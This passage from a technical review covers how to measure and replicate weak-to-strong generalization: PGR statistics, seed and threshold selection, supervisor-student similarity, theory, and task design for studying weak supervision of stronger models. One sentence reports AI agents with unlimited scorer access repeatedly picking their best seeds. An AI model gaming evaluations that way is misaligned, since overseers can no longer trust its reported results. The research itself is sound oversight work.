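Burns and colleagues report medians across their language tasks. A median is safer than a mean, but it can hide a few severe failures. Dividing the total gain by the total gap lets those failures affect the result without letting the narrowest gap dominate it. This method gives more weight to datasets with wide gaps, so a careful report would also include the individual results.

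### Picking the best seed

Training the same student with different random seeds gives slightly different accuracies. If they vary with a standard deviation of 1 point, the best of ten seeds will score about 1.5 points above the average. Reporting only that seed would add 0.31 to PGR on the GPT-2 run's 4.9-point gap, and 0.06 on a 25-point gap, without any improvement in the method. The chosen model may really be slightly better than the others, but someone who repeats the experiment with a new seed probably won't get the same advantage.

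Choosing a filtering threshold by its test score has the same effect. Shi and colleagues tried four thresholds for the first stage of their method on GSM8K, and the final accuracies ranged from 80.74% to 81.50%. These correspond to PGRs of about 107% to 120.5%, and the headline figure is the highest. All four accuracies are far above that of plain training, so the method helps at every threshold tried, but reporting only the best one exaggerates the gain.

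The bias grows with the number of attempts, and automation makes it easy to run many. Wen and colleagues found that AI agents with unlimited access to the scoring system repeatedly picked their best seeds. The remedy is to make every choice on a validation set and evaluate on the test set once, with the same number of seeds for the supervisor, student and ceiling.

### What to report

A report should put the three raw scores and the number of test questions next to every PGR. Some researchers have moved away from the ratio. *Weak-to-Strong Reasoning* relies on test accuracy because differences in PGR between supervisors were uninformative. *When In-Distribution Gains Fail* (2026), a study of reward models, gives the gap between student and ceiling in points. When training and test data came from the same source, its best method finished an average of 0.11 points above the ceiling, a difference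 small enough to read as a tie.

Raw scores also let readers catch mistakes. For Llama 3 on MATH, Shi and colleagues give the plainly trained student's accuracy as 18.2%, but their PGR figures and other accuracies are consistent only if it was 27.2%.

Three seeds are a reasonable minimum for a small project, and the report should show the result of each. It still needs a confidence interval for the choice of questions, because every seed is scored on the same test set. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) similarly notes that a smooth training curve does not show how the scores would change with other questions. OpenAI's code prints a standard error beside each accuracy but leaves it out of the summary file, so users have to save it themselves.

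The simplest way to get an interval for PGR is to resample the test questions. The experimenter draws 1,000 questions at random from the 1,000 in the test set, allowing repeats, and recalculates all three scores and the PGR. After doing this a few thousand times, the experimenter takes the middle 95% of the PGR values as the interval. Questions that share a passage should stay together in each draw, which *evalci* can do automatically. If the ceiling score is at or below the supervisor's in many draws, the gap is too narrow for PGR and the report should give only the gain in points.

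It is better to exclude such datasets beforehand by setting a minimum gap between the supervisor and the ceiling. With 1,000 test questions and 90% agreement between student and supervisor, an experiment has an 80% chance of detecting a gain of 2.8 points. To detect a PGR of 0.3, the gap must therefore be at least 2.8 / 0.3, or about 9 points. With 5,000 questions, about 4 points would be enough. Both figures leave out variation between seeds, so the real threshold should be somewhat higher. Measuring the gap takes only the supervisor and the ceiling, so a replicator can check it on validation questions and publish the list of excluded datasets before training any students.

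## Choosing the weak and the strong model

A replicator can get a wide enough gap by picking a student that is larger, newer or better pretrained than its supervisor. These properties usually change together, so a single pair can't show which one mattered. EleutherAI's pair, Qwen 0.5B and Llama 3 8B, differs in size, capability and developer, and probably also in which questions each model gets wrong. Studies that compare several pairs suggest that parameter count matters less than the words "weak" and "strong" imply.

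### Size and capability

Guo and Yang used Llama 2 7B to supervise three students. Mistral 7B is about the same size as this supervisor, Llama 3 8B is slightly larger, and Llama 2 13B is nearly twice as large. With plain fine-tuning, the students' gains over the supervisor and the gaps they had to close were as follows, in percentage points:

| Student | HellaSwag (gain / gap) | MMLU (gain / gap) | ETHICS commonsense (gain / gap) |
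|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 13B | 1.1 / 5.4 | 4.0 / 10.5 | −11.8 / 5.2 |
| Mistral 7B | 4.1 / 10.1 | 10.5 / 19.0 | −5.6 / 10.8 |
| Llama 3 8B | −1.5 / 9.0 | 4.4 / 20.5 | −18.5 / 7.5 |

The largest student had the lowest ceiling on all three tasks. Mistral, no larger than its supervisor, gained the most on HellaSwag and MMLU and lost the least on ETHICS.

A high ceiling didn't guarantee a large gain either. Llama 3's ceiling was within 1.5 points of Mistral's on HellaSwag and MMLU, yet Llama 3 gained less than half as much as Mistral on MMLU and fell below its supervisor on HellaSwag. On GSM8K, Llama 3 gained the most of the three models, but only 1.3 points. The table has one figure per cell and no error bars, so only the larger differences deserve much trust.

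When Mistral supervised Llama 3, the gap shrank to 3.0 points on MMLU, and the supervisor scored above the ceiling on ETHICS as well as on HellaSwag. The ceiling score on the task itself is a better guide to which model is stronger than release date or parameter count, which would have led someone to expect Llama 3 to be clearly stronger.

Theory also suggests that the student doesn't need to be bigger than its supervisor. *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) studies linear regression in which the student and supervisor have the same capacity and train by the same rule. The student can outperform its supervisor as long as a resource shared by the two training stages stays within a middle range. Too little of it keeps the student from learning the true pattern, and too much lets the student learn the supervisor's errors.

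### Overlap in errors

Two models with the same accuracy can get different questions wrong, so each can correctly answer some questions that the other misses. In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) tested whether students gain more from supervisors whose errors differ from their own. They paired four supervisors of roughly 1 to 3 billion parameters (Gemma 2 2B, Qwen2.5 1.5B, Llama 3.2 3B and Phi-2) with three students of 7 to 9 billion (Gemma 2 9B, Qwen2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B). They trained every pair on 15 of the original language datasets, 180 runs in total, using EleutherAI's code with adapters and the confidence loss.

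Before training each student on weak labels, they measured how similar it was to its supervisor. Their measure, called CAPA, is the agreement between two models beyond what their accuracies alone would produce:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

The observed agreement on one question is the probability that the two models would choose the same option if each drew its answer at random from its own predicted probabilities. This is Σ p₁(o) · p₂(o), summed over the options o and then averaged over all questions. If q₁ and q₂ are the average probabilities that the models give to the correct answer, then on yes-or-no questions

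chance agreement = q₁q₂ + (1 − q₁)(1 − q₂)

With more than two options, the second term is smaller, because two wrong models may choose different wrong answers.

Suppose two fully confident models each answer 80% of yes-or-no questions correctly. If their errors were unrelated, they would agree on 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 68% of the questions. If they agree on 84%, κ is (0.84 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) = 0.5. A κ of 1 means identical predictions, 0 means the overlap expected by chance, and a negative value means less overlap than that.

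Across the runs, similarity and gain had a correlation of −0.85, so students gained more where they differed more from their supervisors. Gain is the student's improvement over its own accuracy before weak training, not over its supervisor's. When Goel and colleagues controlled for the difference in accuracy between supervisor and student, the correlation weakened to −0.35. Similarity alone accounts for 72% of the variation in gains, but for only 12% of the variation left after controlling for the accuracy difference.

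The remaining correlation doesn't prove that dissimilarity causes the gain. Similarity varied mainly between tasks and little between pairs on the same task, so the correlation provides little evidence about whether a less similar supervisor would help on a given task. Tasks where the student starts close to guessing would produce the same pattern, because such a student agrees with any supervisor only about as often as chance predicts and has the most room to improve. The 180 runs come from only 15 tasks and aren't independent, so the reported significance level (p < 0.01) may overstate the evidence.

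Goel and colleagues say that establishing a cause would require making a model less similar to another without making it less capable, which they call an open problem. *Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?* (2025) gives some theoretical support for a causal link, since the gain in its mathematical model rises as the similarity between teacher and student falls.

#### When weak labels make the student worse

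Goel and colleagues also tried SmolLM 1.7B, Qwen2.5 0.5B and Llama 3.2 1B as supervisors, but dropped all three because the gain was negative on some tasks. These supervisors were less accurate than the students were before training, and training on their labels lowered the students' accuracy.

Supervisors this small are common in low-budget replications, and PGR can be positive even when their labels make the student less accurate. In a hypothetical case, a student starts at 80%, trains on labels from a supervisor at 70%, and ends at 76%, with a ceiling of 88%. Its PGR is 6 / 18, or 0.33, which looks like a success, but training lowered its accuracy by 4 points. A replication should therefore report a fourth score, the student's accuracy before it sees any weak labels. Goel and colleagues measured this by training a classification head for the original model.

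#### A higher ceiling

These are the averages over all 180 runs:

| Model | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| Student before weak training | 75.1 |
| Weak supervisor | 79.2 |
| Student after weak training | 82.5 |
| Strong ceiling | 86.3 |
| Supervisor or ceiling model correct | 89.2 |

Under the usual ceiling, PGR is (82.5 − 79.2) / (86.3 − 79.2), or about 0.46. Goel and colleagues proposed the second ceiling, shown in the last row, which counts a question as answerable if either the supervisor or the ceiling model gets it right. Under that ceiling, PGR drops to 3.3 / 10.0, or 0.33.

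The second ceiling is higher because only the supervisor is right on 2.9% of the questions. The student could learn these answers from the supervisor's labels, which the ceiling model never sees. After weak training, students got 42.2% of these questions right. They got 71.9% right on questions that only the ceiling model had answered correctly, which Goel and colleagues attribute to elicitation. When both models were wrong, students were right about 12% of the time.

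The second ceiling probably exaggerates what a student could learn, because the student gets no signal about which model is right when the two disagree. Part of the difference may also be noise. Goel and colleagues found that training on a different random half of the data flipped about 11% of predictions. If two equally accurate copies of a strong model disagree on 11% of yes-or-no questions, each is right on half of those, so combining them in the same way would raise the ceiling by 5.5 points even without a weak supervisor.

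A control would be to train a second strong model on correct labels from the other half of the data. If this model also gets around 42% of the supervisor-only questions right, the student needn't have learned those answers from its supervisor.

### Model family

Goel and colleagues published separate results for each supervisor-student pair, so model families can be compared. Excluding Phi-2, which has no relative among the students, each supervisor trained one student from its own family and two from other families. On questions that only the supervisor had answered correctly, students averaged 41.3% with a supervisor from their own family and 40.7% with one from another. On questions that only the ceiling model had answered correctly, the averages were 72.6% and 72.8%. The choice of student mattered more than whether it shared the supervisor's family. On the first set of questions, Gemma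 students averaged 46%, Llama students 40% and Qwen students 36%.

Other comparisons gave conflicting results. In Guo and Yang's experiments, Mistral learned more from Llama 2 than either Llama student did on three of the four tasks. *Contrastive Weak-to-strong Generalization* (2025) used Llama 3.2 3B to guide Qwen2.5 7B, and Qwen2.5 3B to guide Llama 3 8B, with chat versions of all four models. These mixed pairs scored about 1.0 to 1.5 points lower on average than pairs from one family, though the paper's training method still beat the baselines. Together, these results give no reason to expect model family to have a large effect in either direction.

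Architecture alone may matter even less. *Strong Teacher Not Needed?* (2026) trains its models from scratch, so it can change the architecture without switching to another developer's finished model. The student learns from a teacher's predictions during pretraining. Weaker teachers helped with both Llama-style and Qwen-style models, and in one comparison a teacher with 3.8 billion parameters produced better results on downstream tasks than one with 8 billion. This is only indirect evidence, because the student was not fine-tuned on weak labels.

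The main reason to expect a family effect is that related models make more similar mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg et al., 2025) compared 349 models on about 12,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 42% of the time, against 13% for random choices. Sharing a developer raised this rate by 6.6 points, and sharing an architecture raised it by another 7.6.

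Accuracy had a separate effect, raising agreement on wrong answers by about 5 points when both models were one standard deviation more accurate than average. In a second collection of 71 models, the same difference in accuracy raised agreement by about 13.5 points, while a shared developer raised it by 2.2 points.

Goel and colleagues found the same trend with CAPA. They divided 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model only with models in its group from other developers. More accurate models had more similar errors, even though CAPA adjusts for accuracy. Question difficulty explained little of the trend, which was stronger in instruction-tuned models. If overlap in errors limits the gain, replications with newer models may find smaller effects than older ones did, even when the gap between the weak and strong models is the same. Choosing the two models from different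 developers would only partly offset this.

A replicator who wants to test the effect of model family directly should copy the balanced part of this design, in which three families each provide one supervisor and one student. Pairing every supervisor with every student takes nine student runs, plus three ceiling runs and three supervisor runs, for each dataset and seed. Each run of a model with about 8 billion parameters takes up to four hours, so the 12 student and ceiling runs would take up to 48 hours.

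### What disagreement with the supervisor guarantees

CAPA compares the models before weak training. Charikar, Pabbaraju and Shiragur (2024), in *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, looked at how far the student still disagrees with its supervisor afterwards, which they call the misfit. They proved that, under certain conditions,

student's error ≤ supervisor's error − misfit

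so the student improves on its supervisor by at least the amount of their disagreement. All three quantities are mean squared differences, the first two measured from the truth and the third between the models' predictions.

The theorem makes four assumptions:

- The models predict numbers, and the student trains on squared error. The usual yes-or-no tasks use cross-entropy instead.
- The functions the student can learn form a convex set, meaning that any weighted average of two of them is also in the set. This holds if only the last layer is trained, but generally not for full fine-tuning.
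- The true function is in that set. This is known as realizability.
- The student finds the function in the set that fits the supervisor best over the whole data distribution, as if it had unlimited labels.

For example, suppose the inputs 1 and 2 are equally common and the student can only multiply its input by some number a. The true answers are 1 and 2, so a = 1 would be perfect. The supervisor answers 3 and 2. The best fit to those labels is a = (1 × 3 + 2 × 2) / (1² + 2²) = 1.4, so the student predicts 1.4 and 2.8.

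- The supervisor's error is (2² + 0²) / 2 = 2.
- The misfit is (1.6² + 0.8²) / 2 = 1.6.
- The student's error is (0.4² + 0.8²) / 2 = 0.4, which is exactly 2 − 1.6.

The student is the point in its set closest to the supervisor. The directions from there to the supervisor and to the truth form an angle of at least 90 degrees. By Pythagoras, the squared distance from supervisor to truth is then at least the sum of the squared distances from student to supervisor and from student to truth. In the example the angle is exactly 90 degrees, so it equals that sum.

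The student improves on the supervisor only when it can't fully reproduce the supervisor's answers. If the supervisor answered 2 and 4, the student could match both with a = 2, so the misfit would be zero and the student would have the same error as the supervisor.

Disagreement with the supervisor indicates that the student has improved on it only if the student can represent the true answers, a condition called realizability. Suppose the true answers were 3 and 2. The supervisor would be perfect, and the student would still predict 1.4 and 2.8. The misfit would still be 1.6, but the student would now be worse than its supervisor by that amount.

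Charikar and colleagues also proved a version for students that can only approximate the truth and have a limited number of labels. It adds error terms that shrink as the student's best possible fit improves and the number of labels grows. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Bregman Bias-Variance Decomposition* (2025) objects that analyses of this kind often assume realizability without explaining why a larger student is usually needed. Size can also be a misleading guide to which model is strong. Charikar and colleagues found that a less expressive model learned the better representation when data was scarce, so it should count as the strong model in that case.

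Their theorem suggests choosing between supervisors by training a student under each and keeping the supervisor for which the supervisor's error minus the misfit is smallest. Measuring a supervisor's error requires correct labels. Li and Cai (2026), in *Accuracy Is Not Value*, show that some correct labels are necessary for this choice, however much unlabeled data is available. They construct two worlds in which the inputs, the supervisors' answers and the trained students are identical and only the correct labels differ. Training on the first supervisor's labels helps in one world and hurts in the other.

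They also show that accuracy alone is an unreliable way to choose a supervisor. In simulations where the supervisors' errors followed a pattern, accuracy and value to the student had a rank correlation of only 0.34, compared with 0.70 when the errors were spread evenly in all directions. These results cover only linear students and synthetic data, so how often this happens in practice remains an open question. A replicator can get the necessary labels by holding out some questions from the half of the data used to train the supervisor.

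### What the student must already know

If weak labels work by eliciting knowledge from pretraining, a student with too little pretraining should fail however large it is. *On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested this using 154 checkpoints of Pythia 6.9B and 317 of OLMo 7B, taken from across pretraining, as students. The 1B model of each family supervised these students. The task was reward modeling, on one dataset about helpfulness and another about harmlessness. Since the student's size never changed, only pretraining could explain the differences between checkpoints.

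Students taken from the earliest pretraining checkpoints did worse than their supervisors. With more pretraining, student accuracy rose quickly, passed the supervisor's and then levelled off with some fluctuation. The Pythia students that did worse included roughly the first 15 checkpoints, which cover less than 3% of pretraining because Pythia's checkpoints are concentrated at the start. Any fully pretrained model is far past that point for tasks like these, though a harder task might need much more pretraining.

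Yao and colleagues also trained linear probes on the checkpoints. A linear probe is a simple classifier trained to predict the correct answer from a model's internal activations. Over the first 50 checkpoints, probe accuracy explained between 44% and 90% of the variation in the students' accuracy, depending on the model and dataset, while the ordinary pretraining loss explained between 26% and 45%. The probe was the better predictor in three of the four cases and about equal in the fourth. This is less surprising given that Yao and colleagues describe their students as linear layers on top of a frozen model, which makes each student itself a probe trained on noisier labels.

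Their theoretical explanation treats a task as a direction in a high-dimensional space. A randomly initialized model points almost at right angles to the correct direction, and the noise in training overwhelms the small signal that would turn it the right way. Pretraining has to bring the model close enough to the correct direction for the signal to outweigh the noise. In one simulation, students that started well aligned with the truth stayed ahead of a supervisor whose alignment was 0.5, but those starting at 0.7 or 0.9 were ahead before seeing any labels. Another simulation is more convincing because the student started behind its supervisor, with an alignment of about 0.4, and still overtook it when the learning rate was right.

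Some kinds of model can show weak-to-strong generalization without pretraining. *From Linear to Nonlinear* (Oh, Song and Yun, 2025) proves that a small two-layer network with no pretrained knowledge can outperform a linear supervisor. Yao and colleagues accept that such cases exist and limit their claim to language models.

*The Mechanism of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Awano and Suzuki, 2026) examines how specific the student's prior knowledge has to be. In its model, the student only needs to know in advance a smaller subspace that contains the correct direction, not the direction itself. In a simulation with 1,024 dimensions, pretraining narrows the search to a 128-dimensional subspace. Training on weak labels then brings many of the relevant neurons to an alignment of about 0.95 with the correct direction, while the student keeps what it knows about a second task. The number of examples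 needed depends on the size of the subspace, not the full space.

This supports the idea of elicitation, but it doesn't show a student beating its supervisor at the supervisor's own task, because the proof guarantees only that the student's error falls to the supervisor's level. Awano and Suzuki count the student as stronger because it learns the task while keeping other abilities that the supervisor lacks. Their proof also requires the student to generate its own training inputs, almost all from the relevant subspace, which the standard experiment doesn't do.

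The test of the student's existing knowledge that takes the least compute is a linear probe, fitted before the student is trained on weak labels, using a few hundred correct labels from the supervisor's half of the data. If the probe does no better than guessing, weak labels are unlikely to succeed, and it would be better to use the compute on a different student or an easier task. If the probe already beats the supervisor, the student has the relevant knowledge, and the experiment can test whether weak labels bring it out or overwrite it.

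## Choosing the task

The same two models can produce a gain on one task and a loss on another. Guo and Yang's Mistral student, for example, did better than its supervisor on MMLU but worse on ETHICS. Much depends on what kind of mistakes the supervisor makes, because a student can average out some kinds but will learn others as if they were part of the task.

### Random and systematic errors

Suppose a student model has to learn to recognize unsafe requests to a chatbot from 1,000 labeled examples, half of them unsafe. In the first version of the experiment, the experimenter flips 200 of the correct labels at random. About 80% of the labels on any large group of similar unsafe requests are still "unsafe", so a student that fits the labels as well as possible will give such requests an 80% chance of being unsafe. Because that is above 50%, the student classifies them correctly. If it doesn't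 memorize individual labels, its accuracy on new requests can be close to 100%.

In the second version, the supervisor calls every request containing the word "please" safe and gets all the others right. If 200 of the 500 unsafe requests contain the word, the labels are again 80% accurate. But all 200 of those requests now have the wrong label, so there is no correct majority among them for the student to learn from. More data labeled this way only makes the supervisor's rule easier to learn. The student can beat its supervisor only if pretraining has taught it enough about what is unsafe to outweigh the labels.

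| | 20% flipped at random | 20% wrong through the "please" rule |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of the labels | 80% | 80% |
| Accuracy of a student that fits them best | 100% | 80% |
| PGR, if the ceiling is 100% | 1 | 0 |
| Highest possible agreement with new weak labels | 80% | 100% |

In the second version, stopping training at the point of highest agreement with the held-out weak labels selects the wrong student, as the last row shows. A student that has learned what is really unsafe agrees with 80% of those labels, while one that has learned the "please" rule agrees with all of them.

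The errors of real supervisors fall somewhere between these extremes. Burns and colleagues suggest that weak-to-strong generalization may be difficult partly because students can learn to imitate their supervisors' systematic errors. When they added random noise to the weak labels, the students imitated their supervisors less closely, but the students' final performance didn't improve.

PGR alone doesn't show whether a student copied its supervisor's errors. Suppose the supervisor is wrong on a share w of yes-or-no test questions. The student repeats a share c of those errors (the copy rate) and gets wrong a share s of the questions that the supervisor got right. Then

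student − supervisor = w(1 − c) − (1 − w)s

With w = 0.2, c = 0.6 and s = 0.05, the student gains 8 points and loses 4, for a net gain of 4, even though it has copied most of the errors. To test for a particular fault, such as the "please" rule, a replicator can calculate the copy rate on only the questions where that fault produces the wrong answer.

### From yes-or-no questions to written answers

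The weak-to-strong gain is fairly reliable for binary classification on ordinary language datasets. EleutherAI found it on 21 datasets, and Goel and colleagues found it on average across 15 of the original tasks.

In *A Pilot Study of Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Safety, Toxicity, and Legal Reasoning*, Ye, Xiao and Hui (2024) wanted tasks closer to the practical aims of alignment. They used GPT-2 small to supervise GPT-2 medium on safety and legal reasoning, and used GPT-1 and GPT-2 for toxicity.

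Their safety task is also a two-way classification. The models had to pick out the unsafe prompts from a set of 6,421 unsafe and 5,047 safe ones, and were scored on accuracy. The supervisor scored 72.5%, the student 75.0% and the ceiling 86.3%, for a PGR of 0.18. The student made only about a tenth fewer errors than its supervisor. Ye and colleagues report no error bars, and with 1,000 test prompts, a gain of 2.5 points could be luck unless the two models agreed on most prompts.

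The dataset may also have made the task easier than it seems. The unsafe prompts came from two existing collections, AdvBench and S-Eval, which had too few safe prompts, so Ye and colleagues asked ChatGPT to write more. The examples they print are essay topics, such as the history of the World Bank. A model could do well by recognizing that style, without knowing what makes a request dangerous.

The legal task, from the LegalBench collection, is to decide whether an excerpt from a privacy policy is relevant to a user's question. This is also two-way classification, and the student again beat its supervisor.

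Only the toxicity task required the models to generate text. They continued a sentence, and an automated scorer called Perspective API rated the continuation's toxicity. The average was 0.259 for the supervisor, 0.222 for the student and 0.200 for the ceiling, so the student's text was less toxic than its supervisor's. Ye and colleagues report a PGR of 0.373, but that is the share of the gap that remained. Their formula gives (0.222 − 0.259) / (0.200 − 0.259), or 0.63. Even 0.63 may overstate the student's improvement, because nonsense can also get a low toxicity score. Both of the student's printed continuations are gibberish containing the phrase "i am a black knight".

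#### Several capabilities at once

*Weak to Strong Generalization for Large Language Models with Multi-Capabilities* (Zhou, Shen and Cheng, 2025) tested whether one student can learn several skills from weak supervision. The experiments used Qwen1.5 models with 0.5, 1.8, 4 and 7 billion parameters, each supervising the next size up. The eight datasets covered math (GSM8K), temporal reasoning, planning, fact-checking, common sense, logical inference and two kinds of science question. An answer counted as correct only if it matched the reference exactly.

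One student trained on all eight datasets did about as well on average as separate students trained on one each, and both kinds of student beat their supervisors. When Zhou and colleagues replaced the math labels with worse ones from a smaller supervisor, scores on the other datasets barely changed. The same happened when they weakened the commonsense and logic labels or removed those datasets. They concluded that capabilities generalize largely independently of one another.

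This lets replicators study one skill at a time, but it also means that good results on seven skills are little evidence of good results on the eighth. The finding may not hold for skills that overlap more than these do.

The students mostly repeated their supervisors' answers, right or wrong, but they corrected more errors than they introduced. Zhou and colleagues then had each student relabel the training questions and trained a second student on those labels. The second student did worse than the first in all three pairings. Mixing in the supervisor's labels helped, but training on the supervisor's labels alone still worked better.

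Zhou and colleagues attribute this to overconfidence. In their account, a student's own labels mostly repeat its existing predictions, so retraining on them reinforces its mistakes, while a different model's labels add some variety. This explanation is plausible, and GPT-2 medium also lost a point when trained on its own labels in the control run described earlier. But the experiment can't confirm it, because it doesn't vary confidence separately from label accuracy.

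#### What changes when the student writes

Open-model results on preferences are positive but modest. Jeon, Sobotka and colleagues (2025), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts*, had Qwen2.5 0.5B judge which of two replies was more harmless. They trained Qwen2.5 7B on its judgments with direct preference optimization, a method that makes the preferred replies more likely without a separate reward model. GPT-4o judged the replies the models wrote. The supervisor had a win rate of 59.8%, the student 61.5% and the ceiling 67.0%, for a PGR of 23%. This isn't comparable with the usual 10% on OpenAI's preference data, because OpenAI scored predictions of human choices, not written replies.

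The standard confidence loss doesn't apply to writing tasks, because it needs a short list of classes and an estimate of how common each one is. A written answer also doesn't come with a probability, so the student's training data doesn't include how confident the supervisor was.

Scoring also gets harder, because a grader who checks only the verdict can count a badly reasoned answer as a success. In one of Ye and colleagues' legal examples, the supervisor wrongly calls an excerpt relevant. The student correctly answers "Not Relevant", but justifies this by saying that the app is no longer being developed, which has nothing to do with the excerpt.

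Written answers make copying easier to detect. Two models that both get a yes-or-no question wrong must give the same answer, whether or not one copied the other. But if both give the same wrong number on a math problem, the student has probably copied its supervisor.

### Faults the student can inherit

Accuracy isn't the only thing a student can pick up from its supervisor. Pawelczyk, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Generalizing Trust*, used Pythia 14M to supervise Pythia 410M and measured four other properties:

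- **Fairness:** the difference between how often the model predicts a high income for men and for women, using US census records.
- **Robustness to style:** accuracy on movie reviews rewritten in other styles, such as Shakespearean English.
- **Adversarial robustness:** accuracy on text altered to fool a classifier.
- **Privacy:** how much of the Enron company's emails an attacker can extract from a model trained on them.

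The experiments compared plain training with training that included a penalty or other safeguard for the property in question, first for the supervisor only and then for both supervisor and student. The table shows whether the student did better than its supervisor.

| Property | Plain training | Safeguard for supervisor | Safeguard for both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fairness | No | No | Yes |
| Robustness to style | Yes | Yes | Yes |
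| Adversarial robustness | Yes | No | Yes |
| Privacy | No | No | No |

With plain training, the student copied the supervisor's unfairness almost exactly but inherited only some of its weakness to restyled and adversarial text. This fits the distinction between random and systematic errors, since a tendency to predict higher incomes for men is a simple pattern that runs through all the labels. That tendency may not be entirely the supervisor's error, though. If more men than women in the data really have high incomes, a model that predicts every income correctly will also show a difference.

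Privacy got worse because larger models memorize more of what they train on. The extraction attack recovered 45% of the text from the student and 18% from the supervisor. The strong ceiling was no more private than the supervisor, so there was no gap for the student to recover. The adversarial result is fragile, since the student no longer outperformed the supervisor when the supervisor had 70M parameters and both models had safeguards.

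#### Unfamiliar data

In the usual design, the supervisor labels questions from the same source it trained on. Jeon and colleagues instead trained AlexNet on normal photographs and had it label photographs with 19 kinds of corruption. The student performed worse than its supervisor on 11 of the 19.

Their text results look similar at first. On Amazon reviews, PGR was lower when the supervisor labeled reviews by unfamiliar customers. Converting the scores to points gives a different picture:

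| Supervisor and student | Familiar reviewers: gain / gap (PGR) | Unfamiliar reviewers: gain / gap (PGR) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B, Llama 3.1 8B | 0.5 / 1.6 (31%) | 0.4 / 4.0 (11%) |
| Qwen2.5 0.5B, Qwen2.5 7B | 0.9 / 1.7 (53%) | 1.4 / 4.4 (30%) |

The Llama student gained about as much in both conditions, and the Qwen student gained more with unfamiliar reviewers. PGR fell because the gap more than doubled. The unfamiliar condition also had more training examples, which probably helped the students. The image results are good evidence that an unfamiliar source can turn a gain into a loss, but the review results don't show this for text.

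#### Spurious correlations

A spurious correlation is a feature that usually accompanies the right answer in the training data but doesn't determine it. In the Waterbirds image dataset, for example, most water birds appear against water and most land birds against land. The mismatched photographs make up about 5% of the original training set.

*Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?* works out when a student inherits this kind of fault. Let a be the minority's share of the supervisor's training data, b its share of the student's, and t its share of the test data. In a simple case of the theory, where the two models represent the background in unrelated ways, the errors due to the correlation are

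supervisor: K(t − a)²

student: K(b − a)²

where K is larger the more distinct the two groups are. Suppose a is 0.4 and t is 0.5, so the supervisor's error is 0.01K. If b is also 0.4, the student's error is zero and it has dropped the fault completely. If b is 0.1, the student's error is 0.09K, nine times its supervisor's.

This happens because the supervisor's background-related errors run in opposite directions in the two groups. A student that can't reproduce these errors learns their average over its own data. The errors cancel out if the student's data has the same mix of the two groups as the supervisor's, and otherwise some of the error remains.

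Experiments with pretrained image models followed the same pattern. When the supervisor had trained on unbalanced data, the student gained on all four datasets if its own data was equally unbalanced. Making the student's data more balanced reduced the gain. The experiments trained only a classification layer on top of frozen models, so it is unknown whether fully fine-tuned language models behave this way.

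A replication should record the class balance and any known subgroups in both training halves. A random split keeps the class balance and subgroup proportions roughly equal across the halves, which is the favorable case.

### Easy training items and hard test items

A random split also gives both halves the same mix of easy and hard questions, but human overseers will probably be able to check only the easy ones. An easy-to-hard split copies that situation by training the student on correct labels for easy questions and testing it on hard ones. Because the labels are all correct, a failure must come from what the student didn't learn from the easy questions.

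Burns and colleagues tried this with chess puzzles, which have difficulty ratings based on human attempts. They trained models on puzzles rated below a cutoff between 800 and 1300. Accuracy rose on the full test set, which would have hidden the lack of improvement on hard puzzles. On those rated 2000 or higher, the models did no better than without fine-tuning, and sometimes slightly worse.

Results on language tasks conflict. *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Easy Training Data for Hard Tasks* (2024) reports that training on easy data recovered 70% to 100% of the gap between an unsupervised baseline and a model trained on hard data. Kordi, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels*, found much less transfer. They estimated the difficulty of each question from the answers of thousands of models, using a formula from educational testing:

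P(correct) = 1 / (1 + e^−(ability − difficulty))

A model has a 50% chance of answering a question correctly when its ability equals the question's difficulty, and an 88% chance when its ability is two units higher. Kordi and colleagues sorted six benchmarks into ten levels of difficulty and fine-tuned Qwen and Llama models of 1 to 14 billion parameters on one level at a time. The models improved most on levels next to the one they were trained on, and less on levels further away. On distant levels, some models did worse than before fine-tuning.

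The studies probably disagree partly because their designs differ. Kordi and colleagues used ten difficulty levels, which separate easy from hard more sharply than two or three do, and compared against chat models that were already competent. Their training sets were also tiny, with about 130 questions per level for GSM8K and about 75 for the story-reasoning set MuSR. Weak transfer from so few easy examples doesn't show that a few thousand would also transfer poorly. The safest conclusion seems to be that transfer gets worse when the difference in difficulty is large, which both studies found.

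Kordi and colleagues also found that human measures of difficulty often fail to predict what is hard for models. The number of reasoning steps had a correlation of 0.49 with model difficulty on GSM8K but −0.08 on MATH. Model-based ratings separate easy items from hard ones more cleanly, but the original problem concerns questions that are hard for people. If the conclusion will be about human overseers, it makes sense to use human ratings, after checking that the models also do worse on the "hard" items.

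An experiment can combine an easy-to-hard split with weak supervision by training the supervisor on easy items and having it label hard ones. The supervisor's errors will probably be more frequent and more systematic than under a random split.

### Tasks that can reveal a failure

A task needs a supervisor that scores clearly above chance and room for the student to improve. Jeon and colleagues' medical exam task barely met either requirement. The supervisor scored 25.7%, about what guessing would give on four-option questions, and the ceiling for the 7B student was only 27.6%.

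It also helps to know in advance which fault the student might copy. In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) built tasks where the likely fault is known. They tested methods that use no labels or only labels for easy tasks, not weak-to-strong fine-tuning, but the tasks would suit it too. In one, Llama 3.1 8B had to choose between a correct and an incorrect solution to a GSM8K problem, while a character in the prompt agreed with one of them at random. Most methods lost more than 10 points of accuracy. Adding punctuation to a random solution usually changed accuracy by less than 5 points. Changing the verb tense usually changed it by less than 2, so a replicator who tried only that might conclude that the methods were robust.

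To turn this into a weak-to-strong task, one could train the supervisor on problems where the character usually agrees with the correct solution, so that it learns to rely on the character. The supervisor would then label problems where the character agrees with the correct solution only at random. The student's copy rate on test problems where the character misled the supervisor would show whether the student had also learned to rely on the character. With 200 such problems, the standard error of the copy rate is at most 3.5 percentage points.

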